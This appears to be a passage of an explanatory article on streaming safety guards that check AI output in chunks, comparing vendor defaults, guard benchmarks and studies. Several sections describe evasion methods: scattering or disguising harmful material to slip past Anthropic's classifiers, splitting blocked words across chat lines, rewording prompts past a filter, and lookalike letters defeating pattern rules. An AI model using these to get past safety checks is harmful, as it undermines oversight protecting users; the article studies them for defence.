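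| Show at once, check every 200 tokens | 96 | 0.02 s |
| Show at once, check every token | 8 | 0.02 s |
| Hold each token until it clears | 7 | 0.02 s |
| Hold chunks of 10 tokens | 6 | 0.2 s |
| Hold chunks of 200 tokens | 0 | 4 s |
| Hold the whole answer | 0 | 12 s |

Under the first policy, unsafe text has been on the screen for almost six seconds before the product withdraws it.

Holding a chunk doesn't guarantee that the user sees nothing unsafe. The chunk from token 301 to token 310 contains six unsafe tokens, which is too few for this guard, so the software releases it. The guard recognises the harm in the next chunk. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in a chunk of $n$ tokens, and the guard needs $k$ unsafe tokens (with $k$ no larger than $n$), the average exposure is

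$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

For this guard, the average exposure is 2.8 tokens with chunks of 10 and 0.14 with chunks of 200. If the product shows each chunk before checking it, the average rises to $k+(n-1)/2$, or 12.5 and 107.5 tokens. Holding 10 tokens therefore removes more than three-quarters of the exposure and delays the first text by less than a fifth of a second. Holding text doesn't reduce exposure if the guard misses the harm altogether.

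Real checks take time, but the model can keep writing while the guard works. Yu and colleagues, who developed the sentence-level guard SentGuard, give a formula for the extra time until the answer is complete. If an answer has $N$ tokens in $M$ chunks, the model writes $v$ tokens a second and each check takes $D$ seconds, the extra time is

$$(M-1)\max\!\left(0,\;D-\frac{N}{Mv}\right)+D.$$

SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 200 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready, and only the last check adds delay. If the model paused for every check, the 60 checks in a 600-token response would add 2.2 seconds. Checking every token with the same guard would add 9.6 seconds even without pauses, because each check takes longer than the 20 milliseconds needed to write a token. The faster text guards that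 Kavumba and colleagues measured take 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so they could keep up.

### What OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA do by default

The three companies chose different defaults for their guard software. OpenAI's holds the whole answer by default until every check is complete. Developers can turn on streaming, which sends text to the user while the checks are still running. OpenAI's guide to the software, *streaming output*, warns that "Violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger" and recommends this mode for low-risk uses where speed matters. How long this content stays visible depends on when the check runs and how long it takes.

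By default, Amazon holds one or more chunks of a streamed answer and checks them before release. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this adds some delay, and Amazon also offers an asynchronous mode.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks the complete answer unless the developer turns on streaming. With streaming on, the default is to show text first and check it afterwards, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user's device keeps the text it has already received. Developers can change one setting to hold each chunk until it passes.

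*Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide on NVIDIA's developer blog, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay, but checks may then miss violations that cross from one chunk to the next. At 50 tokens a second, holding back 128 tokens delays the text by 2.6 seconds, and holding back 256 delays it by 5.1 seconds.

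That trade-off applies only if the product holds the text until it has been checked. If the product shows the text first, as in the guide's example, smaller chunks reduce how much text users see before it is checked, but they don't make the first words appear sooner. The guide also says that checking chunk by chunk ensures partial answers don't expose unsafe content. This contradicts its warning, which is accurate for the default setting, that objectionable text may already have reached the user.

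Developers face a similar choice before the answer begins. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents checks the user's request while the model is running, so the model may already have used a tool when a check fails. A developer can make the model wait for the check instead. The wait is easier to justify when the agent can send emails or make payments than when it only writes text.

### The case for sentences

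Yu and colleagues argue that a sentence is a compromise between a finished answer, which gives a guard plenty of context but comes too late, and a single token, which comes early but carries too little meaning. This is reasonable but overstates the difference between sentences and tokens, because a token-level guard such as Qwen3Guard-Stream also has all the earlier text. Its real disadvantage is that it often has to judge mid-sentence. SentGuard's "sentences" are also short, averaging about 10 tokens.

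SentGuard keeps each new chunk in a hidden buffer and shows it only after checking it. It was trained on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 61,500 complete and partial conversations that Yu and colleagues made from 8,900 complete ones. Some came from asking language models harmful questions and collecting both safe and unsafe answers, and the rest came from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. The labels cover eight kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm, disclosure of personal information and copyright violation.

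The partial conversations mostly end near the point where an answer turns unsafe. From each unsafe answer, Yu and colleagues took up to two prefixes that end before the first unsafe sentence and labelled them safe. They also took up to three prefixes that end just after that point, and labelled these and the complete answer unsafe. From each safe answer, they took only the complete text and one prefix from the first six chunks. SentGuard therefore had good examples of the transition to harm but none that stop halfway through a long safe answer, where a deployed guard has many chances to raise a false alarm.

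The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The first two columns of figures show the share of unsafe answers each guard flagged within two sentences of the start, and the last two show the share of safe answers each guard flagged at any point.

| Test | SentGuard, unsafe flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream, unsafe flagged | SentGuard, safe flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream, safe flagged |
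|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

SentGuard is clearly quicker overall, but most of its lead comes from WildGuardTest and StreamSafe. SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same process as StreamSafe's test answers. On the other three tests, its lead is about 3 to 7 percentage points.

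These results are also weak evidence that sentences are a better unit than tokens, because the test revealed each answer one sentence at a time and the two guards differ in their training data and underlying models. A more informative experiment compared two versions of SentGuard, one trained only on complete answers and one also trained on prefixes. On WildGuardTest, training on prefixes raised the share of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. Both versions checked the text at the same points, so the gain came from the training, not the choice of unit. To test the unit itself, researchers would have to run one guard at several checking intervals, with the same false alarm rate each time.

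Stopping early also saves computation. On average, SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after reading 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the test, which avoided generating between 64 and 451 tokens per answer.

### Checking often and reading widely are different choices

Checking more often lets a guard react sooner, but the kinds of harm it can recognise depend on how much text it reads at each check. A guard that checks every few tokens but reads only the latest text can miss harm that depends on an earlier paragraph.

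With the example settings in NVIDIA's guide, the guard checks 200 new tokens at a time and rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. This overlap lets it catch a violation that straddles a boundary, but not one whose parts are far apart. For a 600-token answer, the guard reads tokens 1 to 200, then 151 to 400, then 351 to 600. If the answer names a chemical at token 100 and explains what to do with "it" at token 300, no single check includes both.

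SentGuard reads the user's message and the whole answer so far at every check. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 18,300 tokens of answer text over 60 checks of a 600-token answer, compared with 700 under NVIDIA's settings. A guard that keeps its earlier computations avoids this rereading, so wide context needn't require much computation.

Checking the answer together with the prompt seemed to help in Anthropic's tests. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries when separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer, and 2 in 226,000 queries when a single exchange classifier judged both together. The attacks that got past the separate classifiers scattered harmful material through a longer text or disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

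A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. The exchange classifier refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%.

With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally easy to break and each query were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when two later Anthropic systems that also read the prompt and answer together are included. Testers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one and 1 in 198,000 queries to the other. The three systems combined had 8 in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

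However, context may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange classifier read answers with a larger model than the older system used, which made the safeguards use about 50% more compute. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The first of the later systems avoided the extra compute by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending about a tenth of it to a larger one. It used 28% as much compute as the older system and had about the same rate of vulnerabilities as the exchange classifier.

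### Did Anthropic's guard stop answers early enough?

A guard that eventually flags a harmful answer may already have let the useful part through. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked for this in 10,000 outputs from attacks on their system, which blocked 96.70% of them. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the first token that crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with an unguarded model's answer to the same question. It rated 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

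Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system blocks most attacks early enough, which is fair for the system as a whole. But the 1.17% understates how often the answer classifier was late, because the total includes attacks that the prompt classifier had blocked before any answer began. If the answer classifier made 2,000 of the stops, for example, about 6% of its stops were late. The system also missed about 330 attacks completely, so counting the 117 late stops as failures raises the number of failures by about a third.

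### A guarantee for fixed patterns

Guards based on language models make mistakes, so they can't guarantee what a user will see. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, August 2026) proves a guarantee for a much simpler kind of guard, which searches for fixed text patterns.

Each rule consists of two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule once both have appeared anywhere in it. The obvious way to enforce the rule is to search the whole text again whenever a new chunk arrives. Frost's method instead remembers how far each pattern has progressed and reads only the new characters. If $c_1,\dots,c_j$ are the chunks so far, both methods withhold the first chunk $c_j$ for which

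$$\text{both patterns of some rule appear in } c_1c_2\cdots c_j.$$

According to the theorem, the faster method makes the same decision as the full search at every chunk, for any rules in the permitted format and any division of the text into chunks. The software decides before it releases each chunk, so the user never receives the one that completes the forbidden pair.

One difficulty is that a match can disappear. In Frost's example, the rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same text:

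| New chunk | Text so far | Is "color" present? | Is "shape" present? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The first match disappears because the word turns out to be "colors". A program that recorded "color" as found after the first chunk would be wrong. The last match might also have disappeared if the next letter had been an "s", but the software can't wait for that letter without delaying the text.

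The faster method always agrees with the full search on the same chunks, but the result can depend on where the chunks begin and end. For example, both methods block the text if "shape" arrives first, but neither does if "shapes" arrives as one chunk. Frost therefore overstates the guarantee in saying that the way the text is divided doesn't affect the decision.

The guarantee does not cover text that the software has already released. In the example, the user has read "colors color" by the time the rule applies. Each of those chunks was allowed when it arrived because the software could not predict that "shape" would follow, and they cannot be recalled from the user's screen. Withholding the second half of a forbidden pair does little good if the first half is the dangerous one.

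The permitted patterns can include alternatives, repetition, word boundaries and ranges of characters, but they work only with ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols. A paraphrase, a misspelling or a lookalike letter from another alphabet can avoid a match. For this reason, Frost presents the method as a narrow backstop. It doesn't measure how much harmful text the method catches.

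Frost ran the production rules, which consist of four pairs, on 101,653 test cases and found no disagreements between the methods. For a text of 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, the new method took 30 milliseconds and an ordinary full search took 97. With 512-character chunks, the full search was faster, taking 12 milliseconds while the new method took 29. Frost founded the company whose product uses the method, and no outsider had reproduced the tests when the paper appeared.

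### When a filter judges one message at a time

A chat platform can hold each message until it passes a check, but it can't wait for a live conversation to end before showing any of it. Its operators can only choose how many earlier messages to check alongside the new one.

Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied this problem on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. They recorded the screen on public servers for four games and extracted about 2 million messages sent by 105,214 users. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks before a message appears, so any readable text had passed the filter.

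The researchers divided the messages into blocks of 50 and used a language model to find suspicious ones. They read 440 of these and confirmed that 322 were unsafe. The filter often removed explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages, including grooming, in which an abuser gradually gains a child's trust. Some users responded to the filter by splitting a blocked word or a request for contact details across several lines.

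Kaushik and colleagues conclude that Roblox makes its decisions largely message by message, but they had no access to the filter and inferred this from what it let through. The study also can't show how common such failures are. In a test on 2,000 labelled blocks, the language model found only 71% of the unsafe ones, and just 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The paper doesn't report how many of the 322 confirmed cases were recognisable only from several messages together.

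The researchers recommend judging a window of recent messages instead of each message alone. Checking every user this way could be too expensive on a platform with nearly 144 million daily users, so they suggest doing it mainly for users whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked. This is practical because a small number of users accounted for most of the blocked messages. However, it would miss careful groomers whose messages all look harmless individually, and the wider window is most useful for catching them.

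### Spending a limited number of checks on streamed video

Some video generators also release their output in chunks. Checking each chunk can take a lot of compute, because a guard that recognizes events in a video is a large model. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested whether a guard that needs less compute could be used to decide when to run the large one.

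The generator produces five-second videos of 81 frames, in seven chunks. A small classifier scores each chunk using the generator's activations, which takes 1.8 milliseconds. If the score is low, the software releases the chunk immediately. If it is high, the software holds the chunk while a video model reviews it and decides whether to release it. Exposure is the number of harmful frames that reach the viewer before the stream stops.

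| Which chunks the video model checks | Harmful frames shown per unsafe request | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Chunks that the small classifier flags | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

With about the same number of checks, choosing the chunks well worked far better than choosing them at random. Processing each chunk as a moving sequence also made the compute-intensive guard more effective, since a hand moving towards a hot stove can look harmless in any single frame. When Cao and colleagues replaced this guard with one that classified frames separately, exposure rose from 2.35 to 8.26 frames.

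The labels behind these figures came partly from the video model that also served as the compute-intensive guard, which could bias the results in that guard's favour. Cao and colleagues therefore also had 50 people label chunks. On 70 complete videos with human labels, exposure was 48.6 frames with no checks, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with selected checks and 1.2 with a check on every chunk. The pattern holds, although this sample is much smaller.

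For this generator, the saving may not be worth the extra exposure. Selecting chunks reduced checking time from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds per video, but generating the video takes 13.1 seconds. Checking every chunk would add only about 14% to the generation time. Selecting chunks makes more sense when checking every chunk takes longer relative to generating the video.

A filter that read only the prompt did best in the main test, with no harmful frames shown, because almost every unsafe prompt openly asked for harmful content. Cao and colleagues then reworded some of the blocked prompts so that they passed the filter. The reworded prompts produced an average of 14.93 harmful frames without further checks, 2.59 with selected checks and 1.67 with a check on every chunk.

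Selective checking worked least well when the user changed a harmless request to an unsafe one partway through the video. It reduced exposure only from 10.93 to 6.63 frames, while checking every chunk reduced it to 1.48. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the generator's stored record of the harmless opening, which causes the activations that the small classifier reads to change later than the pictures.
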